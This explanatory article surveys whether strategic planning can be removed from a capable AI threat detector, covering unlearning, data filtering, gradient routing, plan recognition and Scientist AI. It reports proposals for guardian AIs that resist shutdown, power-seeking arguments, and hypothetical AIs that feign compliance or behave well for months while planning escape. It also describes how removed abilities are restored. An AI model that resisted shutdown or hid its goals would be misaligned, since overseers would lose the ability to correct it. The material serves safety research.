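# Suppressing strategic planning in an otherwise highly capable AI

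## What does it mean to take strategic planning out of a capable AI?

Strategic planning means choosing present actions by working out their effects over many later steps, including how other agents will respond. Some people who work on AI safety would like a very capable system that cannot do this. They have in mind a detection system, which would recognise a cyberattack, an engineered virus or a secret weapons project before anyone could hide it, then tell people and leave the response to them. Nobody yet knows whether developers can build an AI that is superhuman at detection but incapable of scheming, or whether it would stay incapable of scheming.

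### Guardians that plan

The idea of a guardian AI predates the idea of keeping one from planning. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) described a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would restrain dangerous technology for up to 200 years and then hand control to a more intelligent successor. This machine would certainly plan, because Goertzel gives it explicit goals and a mechanism that picks the actions it calculates will best serve them, which is roughly what planning is.

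The night-watchman superintelligence is a recent related proposal. Eric Neyman's 2025 essay *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* takes the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal state, which keeps the peace and does little else, and gives its job to a superhuman AI. Despite this narrow purview, the AI would have wide powers. It would stop invasions and bioterrorism, block or audit rival superintelligences, improve itself, and resist any attempt to shut it down outside procedures that the major powers had agreed beforehand. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) extends the scheme to space, with a copy aboard every probe that leaves the solar system. It lists as one drawback that a bug shared by all the copies would be a disaster, since each copy would have a decisive advantage over the colony it guards.

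People fear that guardians like these, which work out the long-run effects of their actions, can also work out that a shutdown would stop them from reaching their goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel replied that Omohundro's arguments are mainly evolutionary and apply to an AI competing for survival against rough equals, which the Nanny would not have. This reply seems weak, because a planner can find that more resources and fewer interruptions help with most goals even if it has no competitors. Goertzel's design also includes some of this drive on purpose, since one of the Nanny's goals is to prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals.

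Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a different objection, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI*. They argued that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully benevolent superintelligence, though the Nanny is meant to buy time for that same work. (Neyman's essay assumes that people have largely solved those problems already.) Removing planning is an attempt to avoid this difficulty. If planning is what makes the guardian dangerous, perhaps the part that watches can do without it. Neyman allows for a split of roughly this kind, with one system deciding on actions, another checking them and a third carrying them out. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) uses a predictor that has no agency and keeps all agency in a scaffold, which is outside software that calls a model repeatedly and gives it memory,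 tools or search.

### Ability, disposition and goals

Two hypothetical programs read a company's network logs. At three in the morning, an account that normally handles invoices starts copying the password database, and both programs alert the security team. On most days nobody could tell them apart, but one of them also works out that its read-only account limits what it can see, that engineers approve access requests quickly during an incident, and that an alarm late on Friday would reach the engineer who asks the fewest questions.

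A system might behave like the harmless program for different reasons. It may lack the ability, meaning that no part of its network can carry out the second program's calculation, whatever anyone asks it to do. It may have the ability but also a settled disposition not to use it. Or it may have no goal that wider access would serve, and so no reason to plan to get that access.

A model's dispositions are comparatively easy to shift. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) traced a model's preference between sooner and later outcomes to particular internal activity, and intervening on that activity moved the preference in either direction. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) shifted the same kind of preference in Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, by adding a fixed vector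 to the model's internal activity as it ran. The vector came only from questions with one short-term and one long-term answer, but it also changed the model's choices between money now and money later. However, preferring money now doesn't make a person worse at working out what will happen next year. Reversing the vector's sign pushes the model towards the long term, which suggests that the model can still represent the long term.

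An absence of goals also offers limited protection, because a model with no goals of its own may still plan toward one that a user gives it, and a scaffold can keep that goal in its context for thousands of steps. Good behavior doesn't show which of the three conditions applies. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with misaligned objectives may look competent and compliant because looking that way serves those objectives. Lack of ability is the only one of the three conditions that should still hold under a new instruction or a new owner, which is why proposals for a planless guardian aim for it.

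### Where in a model's making the five techniques act

A large AI model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the network predicts the next word over a vast collection of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answers slightly more likely. Most of the model's knowledge and general skill comes from this stage. Fine-tuning continues the process on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as helpful answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores its attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An attempt can run to hundreds of steps with a single score at the end. Such training is a plausible way for a model to gain long-horizon agency,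 the ability to pursue a goal through many actions that depend on one another and to adjust along the way.

Data filtering is the earliest of these methods. Developers remove or mask chosen material so that the model never trains on it. For planning, that material might be war-game records and the step-by-step logs of other AI agents. Unlearning is used after the model has acquired the skill. Developers change the weights so that performance falls sharply on a forget set, the examples of what the model should lose, but holds steady on a retain set, the examples of what it should keep.

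Training from scratch on one narrow task skips broad pretraining. The model is trained only on data for that task, such as labeled network traffic, in the hope that it won't learn to plan if it never needs to. Distillation starts with a finished general model, the teacher, and trains a second model, the student, to imitate the teacher's outputs on the detection task alone. Myopic training rewards each step only for its immediate result. Its proponents hope this produces myopic cognition, meaning reasoning that ignores later consequences, but a model trained this way may still take them into account.

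### The case for removing abilities

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper made an influential case for removing abilities from a model rather than relying on training it to behave. He proposed "safely scoped" models, which have only the knowledge their application requires. Casper observed that people kept getting around safety training with clever prompts, and that in one experiment as few as ten fine-tuning examples undid it. The better reason for removing abilities is that testers cannot look for dangers they have not imagined, but a model limited to what its job requires will lack the means to cause many of them anyway.

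Casper distinguished passive scoping, a whitelist that leaves the model only the abilities it needs for its job, from active scoping, a blacklist of abilities to remove. Narrow training and distillation are passive, and unlearning is active. Casper also said that researchers had edited facts and tendencies in models but had done little work on skills, which include planning.

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, turn this into a general claim: capability control should be a separate goal from alignment. Alignment aims at a model that follows human intentions and values, and these depend on context. An answer that suits a classroom may be unacceptable elsewhere, which is why attackers dress up harmful requests as educational ones. Capability control sets limits that hold in every context, including against people who are trying to break them. The paper sorts the available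 means into three layers:

- control of the training data;
- control of the weights and the model's internal representations;
- control of the deployed system, through filters, monitors and restrictions on tools.

Filtering and narrow training belong to the data layer, while unlearning and myopic training belong to the learning layer. Distillation belongs to both, since the student learns from data that the teacher produced. A rule that bars a detector from calling tools or running in a loop would be a system-level control. Siddiqui and colleagues want all the layers used together because each fails in a different way.

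Planning fits this scheme imperfectly. Their leading example of a forbidden ability is detailed guidance on making pathogens more lethal, which a competent reader can recognise on the page. Planning is a way of arriving at an output, and the same security alert could come from a program that planned or from one that did not. An objection they consider, the "futility of removal", also has more force here. It holds that a large model's knowledge is too diffuse and interconnected to cut out without damaging general reasoning. They reply that making an ability expensive to recover is useful in itself, because most attackers have limited resources. That is a fair reply about attackers, but the people most likely to restore planning in a guardian are its own operators, who might do so by accident in a routine update, or on purpose and with a large budget.

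### Never learned, or learned and suppressed

The stage at which a technique acts matters because a model that never formed an ability can behave the same as one whose ability is suppressed. In 2023, Samyak Jain and colleagues fine-tuned small models on artificial tasks where they could inspect what changed inside. They found that fine-tuning seldom altered the underlying ability. It mostly added a thin "wrapper" on top, now the usual image for suppression, and a little further training could undo the wrapper and restore the ability. Researchers have since observed relearning, the recovery of a removed ability through further fine-tuning, in larger models too.

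Siddiqui and colleagues place the methods along this line. Steering a model's activity as it runs can only suppress a capability, because the weights don't change. Training on demonstrations or human preferences also mostly suppresses. Filtering and unlearning are meant to remove the capability, although recent evidence of latent traces casts doubt on whether unlearning does so. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that stronger suppression does not necessarily mean better removal.

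Gradient routing falls between the two cases. It steers training so that an unwanted ability forms in one small part of the network, which the developers then delete. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, it works better than filtering in simple settings where some of the harmful data is mislabeled, though how much it reduces general ability is still unclear. To use it on planning, developers would first have to identify, at least roughly, which data teaches planning.

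Even if strategic planning were completely removed from a model's weights, the system that uses the model might still be able to plan. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent whose weights no longer hold a private fact may still find it in stored notes or through a web search. Similarly, a scaffold could repeatedly prompt a model to predict what would probably happen next and to judge which of two outcomes is worse, then build a plan from the answers. A model that is good at detecting threats could presumably do both.

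### What researchers have tried

Most of the evidence on these techniques is indirect. Researchers have removed knowledge of biology, a language or arithmetic. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), for instance, worked on mathematics, Python coding and the comprehension of seven languages in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*. Other researchers have studied planning, but in small networks that play games. Searches of the preprint literature up to early December 2026 found no experiment that tried to remove planning itself from a large model.

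Shi and Wang (2026), in *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*, come closest. They trained agents to stop reproducing specific sequences of actions, such as a poisoned routine that finishes a household chore but adds a covert step. For each task, their method collects a batch of the model's fresh attempts and adds the forbidden sequence, scored just below the worst attempt. Training then pushes the model away from that sequence as a whole, while comparing the real attempts with one another as usual. In a simulated household, on tasks that involve cleaning an object and putting it somewhere, exact repetition of the forbidden sequences fell from 33.9% to 1.4%, while task success fell only from 91.5% to 88.4%. The agent had found other ways to complete the tasks, so the experiment removed particular plans and relied on whatever planning ability the agent had.

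Negative preference optimization, a cruder method in the same comparison, may be more informative. This standard unlearning technique, which makes unwanted outputs less likely, cut success at the cleaning tasks to 1.2%. On the other five kinds of household task, the agent still succeeded 85.6% of the time, against 87.3% before. This suggests that unlearning from examples of plans destroys competence at the multi-step tasks in those examples but spares whatever they have in common with other tasks. The inference is modest because the model had three billion weights and was doing simple chores, some of which it may have performed by routine.

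Researchers have also interfered directly with look-ahead, in which a network represents future steps and uses them to choose its present output. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen3 models incomplete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", a model must already represent the next word, "accountant". They found features that represented the coming word, and setting these to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". The ability grew with size, and only models with at least 14 billion weights succeeded consistently. But the plan here is only a word or two long, and the features seem to represent the word "accountant" in any context. Deleting them would damage the model's ability to handle that word but leave its planning otherwise intact.

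Models also differ in where look-ahead happens. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models from three families complete rhyming couplets, and at the line break they swapped in the internal state from a poem with a different rhyme. The swap redirected the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Google's Gemma-3-27B. It did almost nothing in every other model, even though a simple classifier could read the coming rhyme from the same spot in the largest of them. A developer who found information about upcoming words in a model and deleted it there might therefore not change how the model chooses its words.

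The most direct interference with multi-step plans was done in a much smaller system, a game-playing network trained by reinforcement learning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) located the network's internal representation of its intended route through a puzzle and overwrote parts of it. The network then formed and followed a worse route. This shows that the representation steers the network's behaviour, which makes it a candidate for removal. However, the experiment replaced one plan with another rather than removing planning, and it used a network that only solved puzzles.

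## Can a system detect hidden threats without being able to plan?

Removing a detection system's ability to plan makes sense only if the system can still detect threats. It probably can for many of them. Concealed plans are harder to detect, because a system that has seen only a few steps of a plan has to work out where they lead, which is close to planning.

### Recognising a plan by making one

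Suppose an employee copies a customer list on Monday, asks for access to the billing system on Wednesday and clears out their desk on Friday. Each step has an innocent explanation. An investigator who suspects theft will ask what a thief in that job would do, and then check how well the three steps match that.

Computer scientists call this problem plan recognition. Most early programs compared what they observed with a handmade library of plans, so they could not recognise a plan that nobody had written down. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with a planner, a program that takes a goal and a description of the available actions and looks for an efficient sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

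Their method starts from a list of goals that the agent might have. For each goal, the planner finds the most efficient plan, and then the most efficient plan that includes the observed actions in the right order. If the two plans are equally efficient, the observed actions fit one of the best ways to reach that goal, so the method keeps the goal on the list. If the second plan is less efficient, it removes the goal.

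This is too strict for real agents, who waste steps. A year later, Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* gave the example of an agent that wanders a little while crossing a grid to one of six goals. The 2009 method would rule out all six, including the one the agent eventually reaches. The new method instead gives every goal a probability.

For each goal G, the planner now finds the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions O and the cheapest plan that does not. Let Δ be the cost of reaching G with the observed actions minus the cost of reaching it without them. The method assumes that agents favour cheaper plans, in such a way that the odds of seeing O rather than not seeing it are exp(−βΔ) to 1. Because the two probabilities must add up to 1, an agent that wants G will produce O with probability

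P(O|G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

The number β sets how strongly the agent favours plans that require less effort. If β is close to zero, the probability is about one half for every goal, and the observation gives the detector almost no information. If β is very large, the agent hardly ever takes the option that requires more effort.

In a simple example, an account has just read a server's password file, and its only possible goals are data theft and a routine backup. Theft takes 10 steps if it includes reading the file and 12 if it doesn't, so Δ is −2. A backup takes 14 steps with the file and 11 without, so Δ is 3. With β = 1, the formula gives about 0.88 for theft and 0.05 for backup. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, Bayes's rule divides each figure by their sum, which makes the probability of theft about 95%. Equal starting odds are rare in security, though. If backups are a thousand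 times as common as thefts, the same observation leaves the probability of theft below 2%.

Ramírez and Geffner tried the method on a simulated hacker who could break into, vandalise or steal from up to 20 servers. The program had to identify the hacker's goal from about 15 possible combinations of attacks. When given only a tenth of the hacker's actions, it ranked the true goal first in every trial, though often in a tie (on average, 1.8 goals ranked first). When given half of the actions, it ranked only the true goal first.

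This hacker took the shortest route and did not try to hide. The program also had a complete description of the starting situation, every action worked as intended, and the true goal was on its list of possible goals. A real attacker who knew about the program could deliberately take a longer route, through steps that fit a backup just as well. To catch that attacker, the program would have to work out how someone would plan to avoid detection. That means reasoning many steps ahead about how another agent will respond, which is most of what strategic planning involves, leaving out only acting on the result.

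The recogniser also contains an ordinary planner. Ramírez and Geffner see it as an advantage that their 2010 method works with existing planners, unmodified. This is a drawback for a guardian that is supposed to be unable to plan, because anyone who entered a different goal would get a plan for reaching it.

### How people read goals from movement

People seem to recognise goals in a similar way. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009) showed volunteers a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals, and paused the animation to ask where it was heading. They compared the answers with the predictions of several computer models. Their inverse-planning models use Bayes's rule to work backwards from the route to the goal, on the assumption that the dot plans its route fairly efficiently. A much simpler rule uses only the latest move,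 and takes the goal to be whatever the dot has just moved towards.

In the first experiment, the simple rule predicted people's judgments almost as well as the best planning model did, with a correlation of 0.96 against 0.97. When people saw the whole route and judged the dot's earlier goal, the correlations were 0.91 for the simple rule and 0.95 for the planning model.

The rule made its worst errors in the first experiment when the latest moves were ambiguous. In some mazes, a gap in the wall offered a short cut to one of the goals, so a dot that went round the wall instead was probably going somewhere else. People noticed this and rated another goal nearly twice as likely, but they could not have inferred it from the latest move alone.

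In a third experiment, people saw the dot make detours through the same spot and predicted its route from a new starting point. A planning model that included intermediate goals scored 0.96, while an extended version of the simple rule scored 0.54. But the planning model that scored highest in the earlier experiments also scored 0.54 here, so the difference may come less from planning than from including intermediate goals.

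These figures all measure agreement with human judgments about the dot, which may be wrong. They suggest that a simple cue is enough when an agent heads straight for its goal. When it doesn't, the observer needs to consider what the agent could have done but chose not to. Someone with a secret will presumably try to keep each new move ambiguous.

### Detecting without a planner

A detector may not need to reason about the attacker. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, can train on thousands of labelled records of attacks and ordinary activity. It picks up the features that distinguish them, such as an odd hour, an unusual volume of data or a fragment of code that several attacks share. Spam filters, which are not usually thought of as planning, work roughly like this.

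Even in plan recognition, a full planner is often unnecessary. In 2009 Ramírez and Geffner also tested a shortcut that works without search. It builds one rough plan for each goal, ignoring how one action can undo another, and counts how many of the observed actions appear in that plan. On two sets of navigation problems, the goals it picked overlapped with those of the exact method by 93% or more. The shortcut took less than a second per problem, while the exact method often took more than 20 minutes.

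The hardest test was to guess which word an agent was spelling with lettered blocks, because many words share letters. The overlap fell as low as 74%, but a fast planner did worse on the same problems, at 59%. The shortcut still needs a description of what every action does, and it still produces a plan of sorts, so the results are better evidence that crude planning is enough than that planning is unnecessary.

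Another reason to expect detection to be easier than attack is that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A solved sudoku can be checked in a minute or two, and a security tool can check a claimed software flaw by running the program on the suspicious input and seeing whether it crashes. But these checks start from a finished answer, whereas a detector watching a concealed plan sees a few early moves and has to infer the rest before there is anything to check.

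Classifiers tend to work on data that resembles their training examples, and an attacker who can guess what a classifier looks for will change the traces the attack leaves. A new kind of attack has no labelled examples. Developers can instead train a system on normal activity and have it flag whatever looks unusual, but a patient attacker can look normal, and many innocent people behave in unusual ways.

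But some traces are hard to avoid. Whoever steals a database has to read it and move it somewhere. Researchers in plan recognition use "landmark" for a step that every plan for a given goal must include. A detector can watch for landmarks without predicting what the attacker will do next. Identifying landmarks takes planning, but people or a separate program could do that in advance and give the detector a list. Security teams could also stage new attacks and use the records as labelled examples.

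In both cases the detector relies on someone else's planning. This should work as long as the people who made the list or staged the attacks thought of everything that the attacker will. But a guardian AI is supposed to stop superhuman attackers, which would presumably find routes that those people had missed.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different kind of detector, called Scientist AI. It would understand the world, including the plans of dangerous agents, but have no goals of its own. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing it.

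The Scientist AI proposal divides agency into three parts: intelligence, goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others), and affordances (what a system can do in the world). Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control in the ways they fear. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and it would have hardly any affordances because it could only answer questions with probabilities.

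Scientist AI has two main components. A world model generates causal theories that could explain the data, and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. An inference machine, which is a neural network trained partly on examples generated by the world model, then answers questions by averaging over the theories. Suppose two equally simple theories explain another AI's behaviour equally well. Under one, the AI's next action has a 90% chance of causing harm, and under the other, 2%. Scientist AI should report the average, 46%, whereas a system that had settled on the reassuring theory would report 2%.

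The design also treats what people write as evidence about the writer. If a log contains the message "backup completed", the system can be sure only that someone or something wrote it. It assigns a separate probability to the backup having happened. A detector needs this distinction because the people it watches may lie and the machines may log false messages.

As a guardrail, Scientist AI would check each action another AI proposes. It would estimate the probability that the action violates at least one plausible reading of a safety rule, and block the action if that probability exceeded a set threshold.

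None of this removes the ability to plan. Bengio and colleagues describe planning as reasoning that predicts which sequence of actions will succeed best, and a system that can foresee a scheming AI's moves can make such predictions. They also want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so that the AI cannot easily get around it. Scientist AI can therefore plan but has no goal to plan for, and they acknowledge that a user with a scaffold could supply one. They propose having another copy of Scientist AI screen the questions and answers for harm, and add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

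Another worry is that the system might acquire goals by itself. People act on predictions, so even a system that only answers questions can influence events, and some predictions make themselves more likely to come true. A system that learned to pursue long-run accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues reply that training would never reward Scientist AI for anything that happens in the world after it answers. Every question would have one correct probability, so the system would have no freedom to pick a convenient answer, and it would keep no memory from one question to the next. Operators could also ask how likely an event would be if nobody ever saw the answer. These replies are strongest for a perfectly trained system. Real networks only approximate the correct probabilities, as Bengio and colleagues concede, and those errors could in principle reflect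 a hidden goal.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that a hidden agenda would be a disadvantage. Shorter theories get more weight in the world model, so a theory that needs ten extra bits to describe an agenda starts out with 1,024 times less weight. A network with limited computing power would also make worse predictions if it used some of that power to plot a takeover. The argument about computing power seems stronger for a scientific assistant than for a detector. A system that watches for AI takeovers has to model agents with hidden agendas and work out how they might plot, so it would already be doing most of that computation.

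LawZero has since developed the design further. Its *The Case for Scientist AI* centres on a predictor whose training never involves acting in the world, whereas current assistants learn to please people. By February 2026, the plan included rewriting the training data to separate facts from opinions, and pairing a creative hypothesis generator with a neutral estimator that judges the hypotheses.

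LawZero has also published a formal safety case, a structured argument for why such a predictor would be safe, and says that it addresses one specific risk. Such an argument cannot show how well a trained system would detect hidden threats. Bengio and colleagues' short-term version is easier to build because it adapts an existing language model into a guardrail, but it would start with whatever planning that model had already learned.

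### Do the abilities come apart in practice?

Computer security offers some evidence, because finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it are different skills. A model can find a flaw by reading code and spotting a mistake. To exploit the flaw, it has to build an input that makes the program do what the attacker wants, often through several steps that depend on one another. Exploitation is therefore closer to planning, though still very different from plotting against an opponent.

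In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it thought too good at hacking for general release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the results of about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

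It is less clear whether the model was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a software library that experts and other AI tools had already searched thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

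This is weak evidence that detection can work without planning. The model seems to have improved much more at attacking than at detecting, but no benchmark for finding flaws was hard enough to measure the change, so the gain in detection may also have been large. Epoch AI also found that Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered. It attributes the fewer false alarms partly to the model's skill at exploitation, since a working exploit shows that a flaw is real. A detector without this skill might notice just as many flaws but report them among many false alarms, unless a separate tool confirmed which were real.

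The benchmarks also provide little evidence about defence. Only one in Epoch AI's index is explicitly about it, and it tests whether models can turn reports about threats into rules for detecting them.

A 2025 statistical analysis by Epoch AI suggests that AI models' abilities mostly rise together. Across a wide range of benchmarks, the main pattern was a general factor, meaning that models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. A smaller pattern picked out models that were good at working as agents but weaker at mathematics and vision. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

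Skill at agentic tasks can vary somewhat independently of other abilities. The general factor is also weaker evidence that detection requires planning than it seems, since scores could rise together simply because developers work on all these abilities at once. To learn whether detection depends on planning, someone would have to suppress planning deliberately and measure the effect on detection.

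### Which detection tasks could do without planning

A detector probably doesn't need to plan when it can identify a threat without considering anyone's intentions. For example, whether a DNA sequence codes for a known toxin depends on the sequence, not on what the customer plans to do with it. A detector can identify known malware and many programming errors in the same way. It can also detect attacks that must include a step people have already identified, such as copying a protected file.

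Detecting threats without planning is much harder when the evidence is a few innocent-looking actions and the opponent expects to be watched. For example, a secret weapons project might buy ordinary equipment through a dozen companies, or an AI that intends to escape might behave well for months. Training a classifier on many cases like these could even teach it to plan. Bengio and colleagues point out that a chess network that proposes its moves instantly may still be planning implicitly.

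A detector that can't plan could still help here by reporting the unusual purchases and leaving people or another AI to work out their purpose. If people do this, the system as a whole will be no better than people at recognizing a disguised threat. If another AI does it, that AI has to be able to plan.

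## Can planning be kept out by filtering the training data?

Filtering works well on knowledge that is confined to a small, recognisable share of the training documents. Models trained without documents about a dangerous subject can know almost nothing about it and still be competent at everything else. Planning is much harder to filter out, because most of what people write about involves planning and nobody has shown which documents teach a model to do it. Developers could more easily leave out the data used to train AI agents. That would probably weaken long-horizon agency, but much of the ability to plan would remain.

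### How a filter works

The most thorough public test of filtering concerns biological weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of some of them.

Their filter starts with a blocklist. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects relevant to biological weapons, and a simple program searched all the training data for those terms. About 92% of documents contained too few of them to need a further check. In the full pipeline, a classifier then estimates how likely each flagged document is to contain dangerous material. This keeps harmless documents that contain blocklisted terms, such as a news report about a hospital outbreak, in the training data. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

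O'Brien and colleagues trained on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For the first 500 billion, they deleted everything the blocklist flagged, or 8.42% of documents. They used the classifier only in one version of the final phase, 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, where it reduced the share of deleted documents from 9.36% to 4.96%.

When the filtered models had to rate each possible answer to a question separately, they did no better than chance on biological threats. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not fall. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text that had been filtered out. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

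Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not restore the filtered biology knowledge, although it quickly undid a rival safeguard. This is encouraging evidence that a routine update won't bring back a filtered ability by accident. But the same fine-tuning might still restore planning, because Wikipedia contains very little about how to make a virus deadlier and thousands of articles on military campaigns, chess openings and palace coups.

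Filtering did not stop the models from using the missing knowledge when it was supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. This weakness may matter less for planning, because a skill is harder to put in a prompt than a fact. But a prompt can still contain a procedure for making plans, or a finished plan to adapt, and a scaffold could supply one at every step.

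### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that deletes whole documents either misses dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless documents or removes a lot of harmless text to catch them. Missed sentences can matter because models can learn from scattered text. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. They therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medicine, as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping neighbouring subjects such as biology.

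A small classifier marks the medical tokens. It reads the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can be about medicine or computer security. Rathi and Radford tried two ways of treating the marked tokens. In loss masking, the model reads them as context but never learns to predict them. In removal, a blank marker replaces them, so the model never reads them.

Removal had the larger effect. At 1.8 billion weights, the largest size trained, the model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents filtered instead, the fraction was only about 1/30. The largest filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology and no worse in more distant subjects.

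Filtering tokens is appealing because developers could delete the sentence in which a general explains why he pretended to retreat and keep the rest of the chapter. But planning is harder to identify than medical content, because most medical words are recognizable without context. "She left the window unlocked" might be an incidental detail or the first step of a burglary, and a reader may need another fifty pages to find out which.

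When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A poor classifier can still work if it marks everything remotely suspicious and the model is large enough to learn other subjects from the remaining data. In their experiments, though, more aggressive filtering always did some damage to other abilities. A filter that marked every purposeful action would presumably do severe damage.

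### Confining an ability so that developers can delete it

Gradient routing, which confines an unwanted ability to a deletable part of the network, works better than filtering when labels are missing. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to end up with one that knew no Spanish.

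Before training, the researchers reserved a few units in each layer for Spanish. A story labelled as Spanish could change only the weights of those units. For some of the English stories, they switched the reserved units off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. Unlabelled stories trained the whole network as usual. At the end, they set the reserved weights to zero.

Leaving some Spanish text unlabelled did surprisingly little harm because, once the reserved units had begun to specialise, Spanish stories changed mostly those units, labelled or not. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After the reserved units were deleted, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens. An ordinary filter would have missed the unlabelled text, and the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

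The method also worked on a messier subject, the biology in English Wikipedia, in a model with 254 million weights. Fine-tuning took 350 steps to restore the model's knowledge of biology, the same number as for a model trained on data filtered to remove biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Training with the method took about 5% more computing power to reach the same level on general subjects.

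*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) scaled the idea to models with up to 5 billion weights. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. Text on virology, for example, always trains the virology module but only sometimes trains the shared network. Developers can then switch the module off for the public and leave it on for a trusted laboratory.

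A model's score on a subject is the fraction of its training an ordinary model had completed when it predicted that subject equally well. A score of 1 matches the ordinary model at the end of training, and 0.5 matches it halfway through. When half the training data had no labels, the switched-off subjects scored 0.60 under GRAM and 0.85 under filtering. With complete labels, the two methods scored about the same.

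The results for individual subjects are the most informative for planning. Roland and colleagues report that a model with 800 million weights and only the virology module on scored 0.07 on Lisp, a rare programming language, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. A comparison model that had never trained on the cybersecurity papers scored 0.72 on that subject, so the high score was not due to leakage in GRAM. Most of what a model needs to predict those papers is also in ordinary text, code and other science, so removing them makes only a modest difference. Planning probably overlaps with ordinary text even more than cybersecurity does. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with useful ones, clean separation may be impossible by any method.

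Gradient routing would help with planning if unlabelled planning in novels changed the same weights as labelled planning in, for example, war-game records. Unlabelled Spanish changes the same weights as labelled Spanish because Spanish stories are much alike. Researchers don't yet know whether a neural network would represent a burglary and a naval blockade in similar ways, but they could find out with little compute by repeating the Spanish experiment with planning data on small models.

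Rathi and Radford, and Roland and colleagues, found that filtering gets more effective as models grow, in the sense that the filtered model falls further behind an unfiltered model of the same size. But Roland and colleagues point out that larger filtered models are still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. People who want a guardian that cannot scheme care about this absolute level of ability, because a filtered superhuman model could plan far worse than an unfiltered one and still plan better than the people who run it.

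### What it costs to put the ability back

In October 2026, researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute and several other institutions published a result that seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on data with all viral proteins removed. These models learn to fill in missing amino acids in a protein, much as a language model fills in missing words.

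As intended, the filter made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left them almost as good at other proteins. From the smallest model size to the largest, skill at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses improved only 36% as much in the filtered models as in the unfiltered ones. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability at every size. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a chip commonly used to train AI, and cost $47 to $79. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* likewise concludes that filtering alone does not make biological models safe.

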